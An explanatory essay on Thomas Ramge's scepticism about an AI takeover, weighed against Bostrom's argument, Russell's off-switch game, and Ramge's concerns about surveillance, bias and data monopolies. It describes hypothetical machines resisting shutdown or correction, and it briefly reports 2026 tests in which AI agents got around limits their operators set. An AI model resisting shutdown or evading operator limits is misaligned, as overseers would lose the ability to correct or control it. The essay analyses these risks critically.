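# Thomas Ramge on superintelligence and the dangers of AI

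## Who Thomas Ramge is and what the superintelligence debate is about

Thomas Ramge, born in Gießen in 1971, is a German technology journalist and non-fiction author. In *Mensch und Maschine* (2018), he explains artificial intelligence (AI) to general readers in about ninety pages and closes by asking whether machines will take power. He answers no, at least for the foreseeable future, and worries more about people using AI against other people. In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine takeover was a serious possibility and that work on preventing it should start at once.

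Ramge came to the subject from journalism. He started as a radio host and television reporter for the public network ARD, and his early books covered political scandals and the Flick industrial dynasty. By 2018 he was technology correspondent of the business magazine *brand eins*, wrote for *The Economist*, and had published twelve non-fiction books and a novel, according to the author note in APuZ (2018), a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). On his website, Ramge now puts the total at about 20 books and more than two million copies sold, and offers talks on AI, longevity, geopolitics and geoengineering.

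Ramge wrote *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018) and *Access Rules* (2022), both about who controls data, with the Oxford professor Viktor Mayer-Schönberger. He also has a doctorate in the sociology of technology. In *KI und Roboter*, a podcast from the same federal agency (bpb), he says his doctorate was about the automation of decisions by AI systems. RelBib's library record, *Ramge, Thomas 1971-*, dates the degree to 2020, after *Mensch und Maschine*.

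The relevant texts date from 2018 to 2023. Reclam published the German book on 16 March 2018, shortly after APuZ printed a lightly altered extract about digital assistants, legal bots and medical diagnosis. The English edition, *Who's Afraid of AI?*, followed in spring 2019, and its publisher advertised it partly with the question of what becomes of humans if "the singularity" arrives. In The Experiment's interview *The Coming Age of AI* (June 2019), Ramge gives his view of a takeover in a single paragraph. The bpb podcast from 2023 is the only one of these texts that appeared after the release of ChatGPT.

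### Weak AI, strong AI, superintelligence, singularity

Ramge borrows the distinction between weak and strong AI from the American philosopher John Searle. As Ramge uses the term, weak AI is any computer system that takes over a task that until recently seemed to require human thought, such as handling insurance claims or writing up sports results.

His most detailed example is a Tesla on autopilot. The car is travelling at 130 km/h in the left lane of a motorway and approaching a column of trucks driving at 90 km/h in the right lane. The last truck signals left, and the car has to brake, sound its horn or keep going. It first uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to establish that the blinking light belongs to the truck and not to a construction site. The onboard computer then compares the situation with the traffic rules, which give the Tesla right of way, and with records from billions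 of miles of driving, in which truck drivers do not always follow the rules. It calculates which option best avoids a crash without losing too much time, and the car acts on the result. Ramge calls these three stages recognition, insight and action.

Ramge calls those driving records feedback data, meaning data on how a system's outputs turned out, which the system uses to improve. If the Tesla crashes, it reports the crash to a central computer, and after the next software update other Teslas will (hopefully, Ramge adds) drive more defensively in similar situations. For Ramge, this built-in correction is the main difference between AI and ordinary software. Programmers used to write out every rule by hand, which works badly for anything people can do but cannot explain, such as recognising a neighbour in poor light. This limit is called Polanyi's paradox. Learning systems get round it because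 people give them a goal and many examples but don't specify the method. Bostrom's argument depends on the role of that goal.

Ramge uses "strong AI" to mean a machine with general intelligence and possibly a self-image, consciousness and interests of its own. No such machine exists, and Ramge calls it science fiction for now. Superintelligence, also hypothetical, is machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The Go programs that beat the best human players do not qualify, because they surpass humans only at Go.

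The singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer foresee or steer events. Again, there is no example. Bostrom (2014) drops the term in *Superintelligenz*, the German edition of his *Superintelligence*, because he thinks people have used it in too many senses and it has acquired techno-utopian associations. Ramge keeps it in the title of his last chapter.

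Ramge also tends to conflate strong AI and superintelligence. He asks whether "a strong AI, a super-intelligence" will emerge that calculates an ever better picture of the world and of itself. Bostrom separates human-level machine intelligence from what comes after it, comparing progress to a train that will probably race through the station marked "human level". He also doesn't require the machine to have a picture of itself in any sense that involves consciousness.

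### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins his argument with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans have this power because of a modest advantage in general intelligence. If machines had a similar advantage over us, our fate would depend on what they did. The full argument has four steps.

1. Machines may come to surpass humans in general intelligence. Bostrom says outright that he has no argument for an imminent breakthrough. He thinks it will probably happen some time this century and adds that nobody can be sure. Part of the reason to expect it at all, as Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, explains, is that people can copy and edit a digital mind and give it more memory and processing power. Brains allow very little of this.

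2. They may improve themselves quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good made the point in 1965: designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than humans at all such work could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom puts the idea as a ratio, in which the rate of improvement equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to make it smarter). At first human engineers supply the effort. Past a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so every gain in intelligence also raises the top of the fraction. Growth then accelerates, unless recalcitrance climbs just as fast. Bostrom does not exclude a slow takeoff, but he wants people to take a fast or moderate one seriously.

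3. They need not share human goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. There is no contradiction in a mind as able as Einstein's whose one aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would still find many of the same intermediate goals useful. They would want to stay in existence and keep their goals intact, and they would want more resources and more intelligence, because all of these help with nearly anything.

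4. People may be unable to correct them afterwards. A machine with the wrong goals would have good reason to stop anyone from replacing it or changing what it wants. Bostrom therefore thinks humanity has only one shot at getting the goals right. Good had attached a similar condition to his own forecast. The ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

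Bostrom concludes that superintelligence poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. He argues that this risk should be taken extremely seriously even if it were unlikely.

None of the four steps requires the machine to be malicious or conscious. The grass-counter would have a use for whatever helps it count, and a reason to resist being switched off. The magazine Skeptic retells Bostrom's best-known illustration, the paperclip maximiser, in which a machine built to make paperclips runs out of raw material and starts on any other atoms within reach. Brundage quotes a blunter case from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong. If its makers told an AI to keep humans "safe and happy", it might follow that badly chosen instruction and "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

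Popular versions often leave out the step about goals. The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay by Ruby Thelot, describes the usual doomsday story as one in which a "quasi-magical entity" outsmarts us, gains enormous power and destroys us all. Without the step about goals, the destruction seems to have been the machine's goal from the start.

The second step is the most open to challenge. Brundage finds Bostrom persuasive overall but thinks the book hardly settles whether a rapid intelligence explosion would happen, and he collects three doubts from 2014 and 2015. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" means being good at many separate mental tasks, so it can't be improved in any single place and there is no obvious way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that putting more effort into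 a technology reliably speeds it up, as the ratio requires, and found surprisingly little. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might impose a limit that both machines and humans would reach.

If they are right, the argument is much less urgent, but part of it still holds. Slower growth would give people time to notice a badly chosen goal and fix it, but it would not make good goals any easier to choose. Brundage points out that Bostrom's work on that problem is useful for weaker systems too.

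### The euphoric and the apocalyptic

Ramge opens *Mensch und Maschine* with this debate. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor, author and Google researcher, represents the euphoric side in Silicon Valley, which sees machines that learn faster than humans as the key to all the great problems of our time. Bostrom represents the "Apokalyptiker", who fear that machines will seize power and bring humanity to an end. Ramge writes that extreme positions make headlines, and that this attention is good business for the people who hold them. He still thinks these positions matter, because they get many people to look at AI more closely. In the 2019 interview with The Experiment, he describes his own book as a search "among the extreme scenarios—whether techno-utopian or apocalyptic" for answers people can follow.

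The debate is still described as having two camps. Diplomatic Courier's *AI Futurist Runs Amok*, a review of Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, complains that in the current debate AI must either turn everyone into paperclips or free everyone from work.

"Apokalyptiker" is about half right as a description of Bostrom. He calls superintelligence probably the greatest and most frightening challenge humanity has ever faced. But he also writes in his preface that many of his arguments are probably wrong, and that humans could in principle build a superintelligence that respects human values. The expert opinion he summarises ranges from extremely good outcomes to extinction. Ramge's remark about the attention market may well be true, but it concerns the motives of the people talking and doesn't refute any of the four steps. Ramge also slants the question by asking whether a superintelligence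 might turn against humans "as in science fiction", which suggests a hostility that Bostrom's argument doesn't require.

Despite their labels, Kurzweil and Bostrom also both treat machines that far outgrow human intelligence as a real prospect. They differ over what happens next, while Ramge disagrees with both about whether any known technical path leads to such machines.

Ramge's view was clearly not contrarian in the APuZ issue that carried his extract, though one issue can't represent German opinion as a whole. In the same issue, the Berlin computer scientist Raúl Rojas said that robots would certainly not become cleverer than humans in this century. He dismissed as nonsense Kurzweil's prediction that computers would have as many transistors as the brain has neurons by 2030 and so automatically be more intelligent. Ulrich Eberl, a physicist and science journalist, considered superintelligence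 closer to science fiction than to the real dangers, and worried far more about autonomous combat robots and jobs. The philosopher Thea Dorn hoped Rojas was right but would not dismiss such visions, because they force people to ask whether they want to follow the present path to its end. Ramge finds the extremes useful for a similar reason.

Ramge spends the first five chapters of *Mensch und Maschine* on automated decisions, the history of AI, how neural networks learn, AI as assistant, salesman, lawyer and doctor, and robots at work. The sixth and last chapter, about fourteen pages long, covers the question of an AI takeover. He says that his main concern is weak AI, meaning what the technology can do now and in the near future, and that the last chapter only touches on what lies beyond that. Yet he also calls the questions about strong AI very important. He writes that this time people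 should weigh the long-term consequences while the technology develops, instead of putting up with them afterwards as they did with the combustion engine. He also allows that the possibility of a superintelligence "could be" a more pressing question for humanity than the threat to jobs.

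## Why Ramge does not fear a machine takeover

Ramge opens his answer with what he calls the good news: artificially intelligent systems will not subjugate humans "vorerst", meaning for the time being. In the 2019 interview with The Experiment he gives his reasons. AI systems are "idiot savants", useful experts in narrow specialties that cannot see the big picture. Computer scientists know of no technical path to a "superhuman, artificial dictator". A machine takeover is therefore nothing to fear in the foreseeable future. If something does wipe humanity out, he thinks, human stupidity is a much likelier cause than AI, by way of nuclear war, dangerous viruses or climate change. (Ramge doesn't lay this out as one argument. The remark about idiot savants comes in a later answer, about ethics, and its link to the takeover question is a reconstruction.)

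Ramge also qualifies much of this. He says nobody knows what computers will be able to do in two hundred years. He expects the question of how to control machines to become increasingly important, and wants developers to consider it in all further work on AI. He says people might at some point need to build switch-off mechanisms, as they do in nuclear power plants. In the book, he writes that humans could no longer control a superintelligence if one did develop, and in the same passage he allows that the question may be more pressing than jobs.

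Ramge's lack of fear rests almost entirely on his view that superintelligence is not coming soon. He does not hold that it is impossible or that it would be harmless.

### Idiot savants

In the extract in bpb's *APuZ 6–8/2018 kurz gefasst* (2018), Ramge calls AI systems "nützliche Fachidioten", specialists who know little outside their own subject but are useful if people program them well and feed them the right data. That was a fair description in 2018. His examples were a bot that contested parking tickets, software that picked clothes for subscribers, and neural networks that told benign tumours from malignant ones. None of them could do the others' jobs. Zweiffel (2025), in *Współdziałanie człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish review of the book's 2024 edition, points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players, will not recognise a horse.

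By late 2026 the description no longer fits the leading systems. One general-purpose model can draft the legal letter, recommend the clothes, discuss the scan and also write software. Agents built on such models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

In Zweiffel's summary, Ramge's last chapter expands on the point about narrowness by arguing that computers solve known problems but do not identify new ones. They find patterns in huge streams of data, he argues, but do poorly where there is no data. The mathematical results count against the claim about missing data, because the machines had no existing proofs to copy. But people had posed those problems, in some cases more than a century earlier, so the results don't show that machines can find important problems themselves.

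Ramge could reply that a system with many skills may still lack judgement about what matters. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who calls superhuman AI a myth, gives him some support. Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that Bostrom was wrong to draw it as a single line with small animals at the low end. On this view, a machine can be far better than people at proving theorems but much worse at judging which theorems or errands are worth doing.

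That may well be true of the systems of 2026. There is some risk, though, of raising the standard whenever a machine meets it, as Ramge himself noticed. He writes that a machine that beats the chess champion impresses people briefly, but that they find it banal once it is a cheap mass product. More importantly, Bostrom's machine doesn't need good judgement about what matters, only skill at achieving its goal. His grass-counter is about as narrow-minded as an agent can be, so an idiot savant with enough skills is closer to what Bostrom fears than to a reason for not fearing it.

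### No known path

The epigraph to Ramge's own introduction weakens the claim that computer scientists know no path to a superhuman machine. In it, the aviation pioneer Wilbur Wright recalls telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years. The brothers took off at Kitty Hawk in December 1903.

Ramge uses the story to argue that AI, too, is having its "Kitty Hawk moment" after decades of failure. He also cites driverless cars. In 2004 about a hundred teams entered a US Defense Department race for driverless vehicles over 241 kilometres of the Mojave desert, and the best vehicle got stuck after 14. Eight years later Google announced that its cars had driven hundreds of thousands of kilometres in traffic without an accident. If breakthroughs arrive like this, not knowing a path to superintelligence in 2019 is weak evidence about whether somebody would find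 one by 2029 or by 2119. Ramge partly accepts this. His book warns readers to be cautious about experts' predictions in times of technological upheaval, and in the 2023 podcast from bpb he calls real breakthroughs unpredictable.

Ramge has an answer to this. Wright's mistake is memorable partly because it is unusual, and Ramge also describes the opposite mistake. AI researchers repeatedly made grand promises, and "AI winters" followed in which even ardent supporters began to doubt. The Wrights also already had gliders that flew, if not very well, by 1901, and Ramge could say that nobody had the equivalent for superintelligence in 2018.

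The paper that introduced the design behind today's language models appeared in 2017, a year before *Mensch und Maschine*, and arguably offered a plausible path to superintelligence. Enthusiasts have since promoted the design as such a path, according to Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024), although experts were still arguing in 2024 about whether language models alone could lead to superintelligence.

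Ramge sees the lack of a roadmap to machines that match humans in every dimension as a reason not to worry yet, but it evidently didn't reassure Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell says that in 1994 he thought AI was very far from posing any risk, and that researchers would find ways to prevent the dangers as these came into view. He changed his mind on a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, even though he realised at the time that the field had no real roadmap to such machines.

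Another difficulty is that Ramge never says how long "the foreseeable future" lasts. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) reports that expert estimates around the time of the interview ranged from a few decades to a couple of centuries, and that a significant number of researchers thought such machines could well exist by 2075. Ramge's "foreseeable future" was compatible with most of that range. As of late 2026, some founders and heads of the leading AI laboratories expect machines with the full range of human abilities within about two or three years. They may be wrong, and they have products to sell. Human-level machines would also not yet be superintelligent. But it is no longer accurate to report that computer scientists know of no path to superintelligence. Many of them think they are on one, and Ramge could now say at most that nobody has shown that this path leads there.

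According to Zweiffel, the last chapter also gives technical reasons for doubt. One is that Moore's law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles about every two years, has a physical limit, because signals degrade once the tracks on a chip become too thin. But this limit applies only to individual chips. Companies can still connect more chips and find more efficient algorithms, so the limit at most raises what Bostrom calls recalcitrance.

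Ramge also apparently sees Gödel's incompleteness theorem as an obstacle to any digital system that examines and tests itself. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and that it cannot prove its own consistency. This would matter greatly if a machine had to prove its next version flawless before building it, but a machine that tries out changes and keeps the ones that score better needs no such proof. Ramge himself describes learning from feedback data as trial and correction. Nobody has shown that human engineers escape comparable limits, either.

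In a review of the English edition for Foreword, Matt Sutherland relays what seems to be another of Ramge's reasons, which is that the best minds in AI cannot imagine even the first steps towards a machine as complex as the human brain. The brain has 86 billion neurons, each with more than a thousand connections. But in the German book Ramge writes that clever machines do not have to imitate how people solve a task, and certainly not the biochemical processes in the brain. If he is right, a very capable machine does not require an artificial brain, and the number of neurons in a human brain doesn't show how far off such a machine is.

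### The off switch

The idea of an off switch is about as old as the worry about thinking machines. Wilks (2019) recalls in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* that in 1951 Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought humans should still feel greatly humbled. In the same bpb issue as Ramge's extract, the computer scientist Raúl Rojas quotes the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's advice to pull the plug if the computers get too cheeky.

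Ramge's comparison with nuclear power plants is more useful than Zuse's joke, because engineers install a reactor's shutdown system before they load the fuel. Applied to AI, the comparison means designing the off switches before dangerous systems exist, which is earlier than Ramge's "at a certain point".

The comparison with a reactor fails in one important respect, because a machine that pursues a goal, like Bostrom's grass-counter, has a reason to keep running and a reactor does not. Russell presses this objection in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do once somebody has switched it off.

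Some sceptics think that takeover fears project human character onto machines. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker sides with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who located the danger in "what man makes of" the machine. Pinker has also complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Ramge would probably agree. The complaint is a good one against film villains, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which has a goal and a way of working out what gets in the way, but no real psychology. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of Russell's book, Dihal (2020) reports that Russell discusses a version of this objection, the idea that AI will lack destructive emotional traits as long as people don't build them in.

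Russell sees some hope for off switches. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), he and his Berkeley colleagues worked out when a machine would have an incentive to let people keep one. Their answer is to make the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
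- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits and lets the owner decide, a sensible owner will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch in the owner's hands. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain that its plan is good. It can turn into a disadvantage if the robot believes that its owner often presses the switch by mistake.

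The kind of off switch Ramge has in mind could work, but designers would have to build the machine's acceptance of it into the machine's goal, and adding it afterwards may not be enough. Ramge could fairly answer that this does not apply to a system too limited to understand what a switch is. The Tesla in his motorway example does not understand that it can be turned off. But this reply depends on the idiot-savant claim, which was much easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. In tests during 2026, AI agents repeatedly got around limits their operators had set.

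### Likelier catastrophes

Ramge gives no figures for his ranking of catastrophes, but Dihal, who studies how people imagine intelligent machines, ranks them similarly. Dihal thinks that superintelligence within our children's lifetime is a significantly lower risk than those children "rubbing sticks together for fire" after a climate catastrophe or a world war. A sensible reason for such a ranking is that superintelligence does not exist, whereas nuclear warheads and dangerous viruses do, and people know roughly how they could kill millions.

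Still, a danger isn't negligible just because another is likelier. If, to use invented numbers, nuclear war had a 5% chance of ending humanity this century and a machine takeover had a 1% chance, Ramge would be right about which is likelier, but the 1% would still be alarming. In a book discussed in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan similarly concedes that the chances of AIs turning monstrous are slim, but thinks people must consider the possibility because so much is at stake.

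The comparison also mixes different outcomes. The children with sticks whom Dihal describes have survived, while Ramge speaks of human stupidity wiping us "off the planet". Climate change seems much more likely to cause enormous suffering and loss of life than to kill everyone. If the question is extinction, his list of more likely causes may be shorter than he suggests.

Ramge's point is stronger as a claim about attention. People and money spent on preventing a hypothetical takeover cannot go toward preventing a nuclear war. Dihal makes this case when she agrees that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but stresses "a few". She notes that Russell's chapter on the debate ends with a blogger's suggestion to get "a couple of bright people" started on the problem. At that point the two sides were close to agreeing on how much effort to spend. Oddly, Ramge asks for more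 than either side when he says that control should be part of any further development of AI systems.

### Two kinds of killer robot

"Killer robot" can mean a machine that rebels against its makers, as in films, or an autonomous weapon, which a state sends out to find and attack targets without a human choosing each one.

The idea of rebel robots subjugating humans is the older of the two. In the bpb issue, Christoph Kehl traces it back at least a hundred years and finds its first full version in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* The idea still gets in the way of serious discussion. Dihal retells an episode from Russell's book in which Russell told a World Economic Forum meeting, strictly off the record, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph had an online article with pictures of rampaging Terminators.

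Ramge dismisses this kind of killer robot outright. People don't have to fear "science-fiction scenarios where machines take control", he says in the interview, and he mocks the idea by picturing a few surviving humans in a zoo for the amusement of superintelligent machines. He is right about the films, but a machine takeover would not need robots. According to the online article *Existential risk from AI*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the idea that robots are necessary a misconception and considers the ability to spread content through the internet more dangerous. Kehl had argued in 2018 that a takeover was science fiction because service robots still struggled to recognise and grasp ordinary household objects, but if Ord is right, that weakness never offered much protection.

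Ramge says very little about autonomous weapons. He doesn't mention them in the 2019 interview, the APuZ extract or the 2023 podcast, and they aren't in Zweiffel's detailed summary of the book either. War comes up in the extract only as an example in a passage on ethics, where a general may sacrifice five soldiers to save ten. The gap is a little surprising, since Ramge starts his book with a race that the US Defense Department paid for. He then moves on to Google and Tesla.

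Ulrich Eberl worries far more about autonomous combat robots than about superintelligence, and he thinks the only solution is a worldwide ban, like those on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons in space. Judging by Ramge's general view, he would presumably agree that combat robots are dangerous, because the danger he takes most seriously is people using AI against other people.

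## Misuse, unfair decisions and data monopolies

In *Who's Afraid of AI?*, Ramge names three present dangers of weak AI: data monopolies, the manipulation of individuals and misuse by governments. He thinks government misuse may be the greatest. He also complains that "hypothetical bluster" about superintelligence distracts people from all three, although elsewhere he finds such extreme positions useful. He discusses bias separately, and it would fit this list rather badly because it can arise without anyone intending it.

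### Surveillance and manipulation

The modern surveillance state Ramge describes does not require strong AI. Cameras with face recognition identify people who cross the street at a red light, and a drone can follow them. Other software recognises a speaker's voice and mood in a tapped call, or searches posts and chats for subversive ideas as people write them. The state can combine phone locations, health data, payments, credit histories and criminal records into a score for each citizen's trustworthiness. Ramge admits that tyrants never needed computers, but he thinks oppression can now become harder to see, because a government with this much data can nudge people into the behaviour it wants without sending soldiers.

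Some of these tools probably work less well than he suggests. He writes, for example, that AI can infer sexual preference from photographs with a high success rate. But a government that trusts an inaccurate classifier can still ruin people's lives with it.

In the interview with The Experiment, Ramge says that autocratic regimes in many parts of the world already use AI to keep or extend their power. He also warns that populist movements could use technology to drag democracies towards autocracy. He gives no examples in the interview, but the book includes one, China's points system. According to Zweiffel's summary, most Chinese people accept the system because it brings them considerable benefits as well as penalties. But popular approval is weak evidence that such a system is harmless, and it is hard to measure among people who know the state is watching them.

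Commercial manipulation is milder. Ramge asks whose interests a digital assistant serves. A dating app might favour users who bought the premium plan. A self-driving taxi might choose a route past an electronics store because its data shows that the passenger wants 3-D glasses, and a health app might raise a false alarm to recommend a drug. He calls most assistants "salespeople in disguise" and accepts this as long as the seller is open about it. In the extract in bpb's journal, he is fairly hopeful that smart sellers will program their assistants to behave like an honest shopkeeper who wants customers to come back. He still wants people to have a wide choice of neutral assistants with a seal of approval, comparable to independent price-comparison sites, and governments to shut down fraudulent assistants.

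This only works if the government isn't deceiving its citizens too. As Ramge points out to The Experiment, firms cannot restrain governments the way governments can restrain firms. In liberal democracies, he looks to citizens to restrain the government, with strong constitutional institutions to protect individual rights. He offers no solution for people who already live under an autocracy.

### Unfair decisions

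The first chapter of *Mensch und Maschine* has a passage near its end titled "Der maschinelle Makel", roughly "the machine's flaw". Ramge opens it with superintelligence and the question of whether machines might wipe people out, but the flaw is apparently bias. According to Zweiffel, who reviewed the 2024 edition, Ramge compares the weaknesses of neural networks with those of people, using the example of a simulated lending decision in which a network can follow paths that look like human stereotypes and prejudices. The book's remedy is explainable AI, meaning systems that show how they reached a result.

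In bpb's 2018 issue, Raúl Rojas explains where such prejudices come from. A learning system learns only from patterns. If 90% of the advertisements for kitchens show a woman, the system will connect women with kitchens, even if nobody programs or wants that connection. Ramge usually describes unfairness as something people do to others with the help of machines, which fits surveillance better than Rojas's kitchen example.

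Ramge describes lending software that tightens its criteria after too many of the borrowers it approved fail to repay. He seems to overlook that the software gets no such feedback on applicants it wrongly turned down, because they had no loan to repay. If it rejects everyone from a certain district, it will collect no evidence that they would have been good customers. Feedback data therefore corrects mistakes that cost the bank money but can leave unfair rejections uncorrected. An explanation of each decision would at least show rejected applicants that their address counted.

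Ramge is torn on privacy. He tells The Experiment that AI must not intrude on people's privacy inappropriately and without their consent. Yet in the bpb extract he blames an alliance of data protection advocates and the doctors' lobby for holding up Germany's electronic health card for more than ten years. He also regrets that patient data, the most important raw material for medical AI, sits in separate legal silos, though he grants that there are good reasons for strict rules in medicine. In the 2018 book, he writes that China is as rich in feedback data as Saudi Arabia is in oil. He considers this very worrying because of privacy and state control, but also a chance to lead many millions of people out of poverty.

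### How feedback data can create a monopoly

*Hitting the Books* (Ramge, 2019), an excerpt from the English edition, uses Google's search suggestions to show how feedback data builds up. Users supply feedback whether they click on a suggestion or ignore it and type something else. More users mean more feedback and better suggestions, which attract more users.

Ramge compares the feedback effect with two older advantages of size. Economies of scale made each Model T cheaper as Ford built more of them, and network effects make WhatsApp more useful to each person as more of their friends join. The feedback effect makes the product itself better at its task. He concludes that feedback data will lead "almost inexorably" to data monopolies unless governments take new measures, and that newcomers will have a chance only in exceptional cases.

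An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Firm A's translation app has 1,000,000 users and firm B's has 100,000. Each user corrects ten translations a year. An app that has learned from one million corrections gets 16% of sentences wrong, and every tenfold increase in corrections halves that rate.

1. After one year A has 10 million corrections and an error rate of 8%. B has 1 million and an error rate of 16%.
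2. Half of B's users notice the difference and move to A, so B has 50,000 users left and A has 1,050,000.
3. In the second year A collects another 10.5 million corrections and B only 500,000. The error rates fall to about 6.4% and 14.2%.
4. At this pace B needs another 17 years to collect as many corrections as A had after the first.

The result assumes that users switch when a rival's product is better and that more data keeps making a difference they notice. The second assumption gets weaker over time. A's extra 10.5 million corrections lowered its error rate by less than two percentage points, and once both apps are nearly perfect, few people will care which is slightly more accurate. Ramge's claim that the leader's advantage becomes more and more insurmountable therefore holds best for difficult tasks, where even the leader still makes many mistakes.

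In *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, Cong and Mayer (2023) derive a similar loop from a formal economic model. In the model, data improves the service, market power tends to concentrate, and individual users don't take into account what their own data contributes. This shows that Ramge's reasoning is coherent, but it can't show how strong the effect is in a real market. *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, a book chapter that builds on Ramge's work with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, concedes that even the older theory about economies of scale does not always hold in practice.

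*A Big Choice for Big Tech*, a 2018 article by Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge, puts Google's share of internet searches worldwide at about nine out of ten and Amazon's share of online spending in the United States at almost half. But both companies also benefit from scale and network effects, so these figures don't measure how much of their dominance comes from feedback data.

More recently, Mayer-Schönberger (2025), in *Why Data Should Be Shared*, stresses a different harm. Citing the economist Ufuk Akcigit, he argues that once companies dominate a market, they often lose interest in innovation and concentrate on protecting their share, and can even let their products get worse. This could be compatible with Ramge's view that products with AI inside improve almost by themselves, since corrections from users will improve an existing translation app but won't produce its successor.

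### Sharing data instead of breaking up firms

In *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data*, Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge call for a "progressive data-sharing mandate". According to Ramge's 2019 summary, digital companies above a certain market share would have to give competitors some of their feedback data, mostly in anonymised form and within the limits of privacy law. The word "progressive" suggests that the duty grows with market share, as a progressive tax grows with income. The summary does not specify the threshold, which would determine whether the mandate covers many ordinary firms (at 10%, for example) or only a few giants (at 60%).

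The Oxford Internet Institute's *Unlocking innovation through data access* describes a later, more detailed version of Mayer-Schönberger's proposal. Large firms would give selected sets of real-world data directly to competitors through standard software interfaces, without a central data pool. He prefers this to special taxes on large firms or breaking them up because neither addresses unequal access to data, which he regards as the source of their dominance.

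The two translation firms illustrate the point. With the same invented figures, the error rates after the first year would be:

| Policy | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8% | 16% |
| A splits into two equal firms | 9.9% each | 16% |
| A shares half its corrections with B | 8% | 9.3% |

The split makes the app worse for A's customers and doesn't help B's, and one of the two new firms could later pull ahead of the other. Sharing data brings B close to A without making the app worse for A's customers. The example slightly favours sharing, because it assumes that anonymised corrections are just as useful and that A will work as hard to collect data it has to give away.

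*Should tech giants be forced to share data?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, compares break-ups with rules that stop a company from combining data across its own products, and finds the effects similar in kind. It also considers data cooperatives, in which smaller specialist firms pool their data. This would leave A unchanged, but ten firms of B's size would have to cooperate to match A.

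There is also a legal argument for making data sharing compulsory. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to take their data to another provider. Prufer and Graef argue in *Governance of Data Sharing* that neither this right nor European competition law is sufficient to stop markets from "tipping" towards a single winner. In the example, the right would have little effect because each user who moves takes only ten corrections along. One of their proposals is a European Data Sharing Agency that would centralise investigations and enforcement.

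CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, warns that authorities would have to supervise the recipients of the data, possibly a great many, as well as the few large donors. This is probably the most serious practical difficulty with the proposal, because spreading data across hundreds of companies can increase the danger to privacy that Ramge also worries about. Anonymising the data helps, but combining it with other records can sometimes reveal whose it is.

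### Regulation and the duty to automate

In 2019 Ramge told The Experiment that governments had to raise their "digital IQ" and regulate AI responsibly without throttling innovation. He described the GDPR as far from perfect or comprehensive, but as a first step towards people-centred regulation. He sounds more sceptical in bpb's 2023 podcast, where he says that state regulation often doesn't work well and that the market will sort things out, but only if the state ensures competition. He and Mayer-Schönberger believe the state must do this by either breaking up monopolies or making their data available to others. Consumers with enough choice can then decide which systems are useful to them. Break-ups are an acceptable option here, although Mayer-Schönberger thinks they miss the core of the problem.

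It is hard to tell whether Ramge changed his mind, because the 2019 interviewer asked about guarding against misuse, while the 2023 interviewer asked how ordinary people could influence technology apart from using what they like. Competition was already central to his earlier books, but it solves only some of the problems he describes. It helps a shopper who can leave a pushy assistant for a better one, but not a loan applicant who can't choose the bank's software or a citizen who can't switch to another government's cameras. Protecting them still requires the kind of rules Ramge welcomed in 2019.

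He is also impatient with people who would hold up useful machines. If self-driving cars can halve the number of traffic deaths within ten years, Ramge writes, "we have to do it". If pattern recognition can save many cancer patients, he says, a doctors' lobby that fears for its income must not slow it down. He calls automation a moral imperative in such cases, and applies the same reasoning to software that teaches mathematics to poor children in South America. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on evidence, beyond a developer's promise, that the machine does better than the people it replaces on the same roads or with the same patients.

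Ramge could also use the imperative to make a stronger case for data sharing than he does. In his motorway example, other Teslas learn from one Tesla's crash, but cars from other makers do not. If feedback data makes cars safer, a company that keeps its crash data to itself leaves passengers in other makers' cars at greater risk. Sharing the data would avoid both that risk and the slower learning that might follow if a regulator broke the company up.

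### Data, chips and money in 2026

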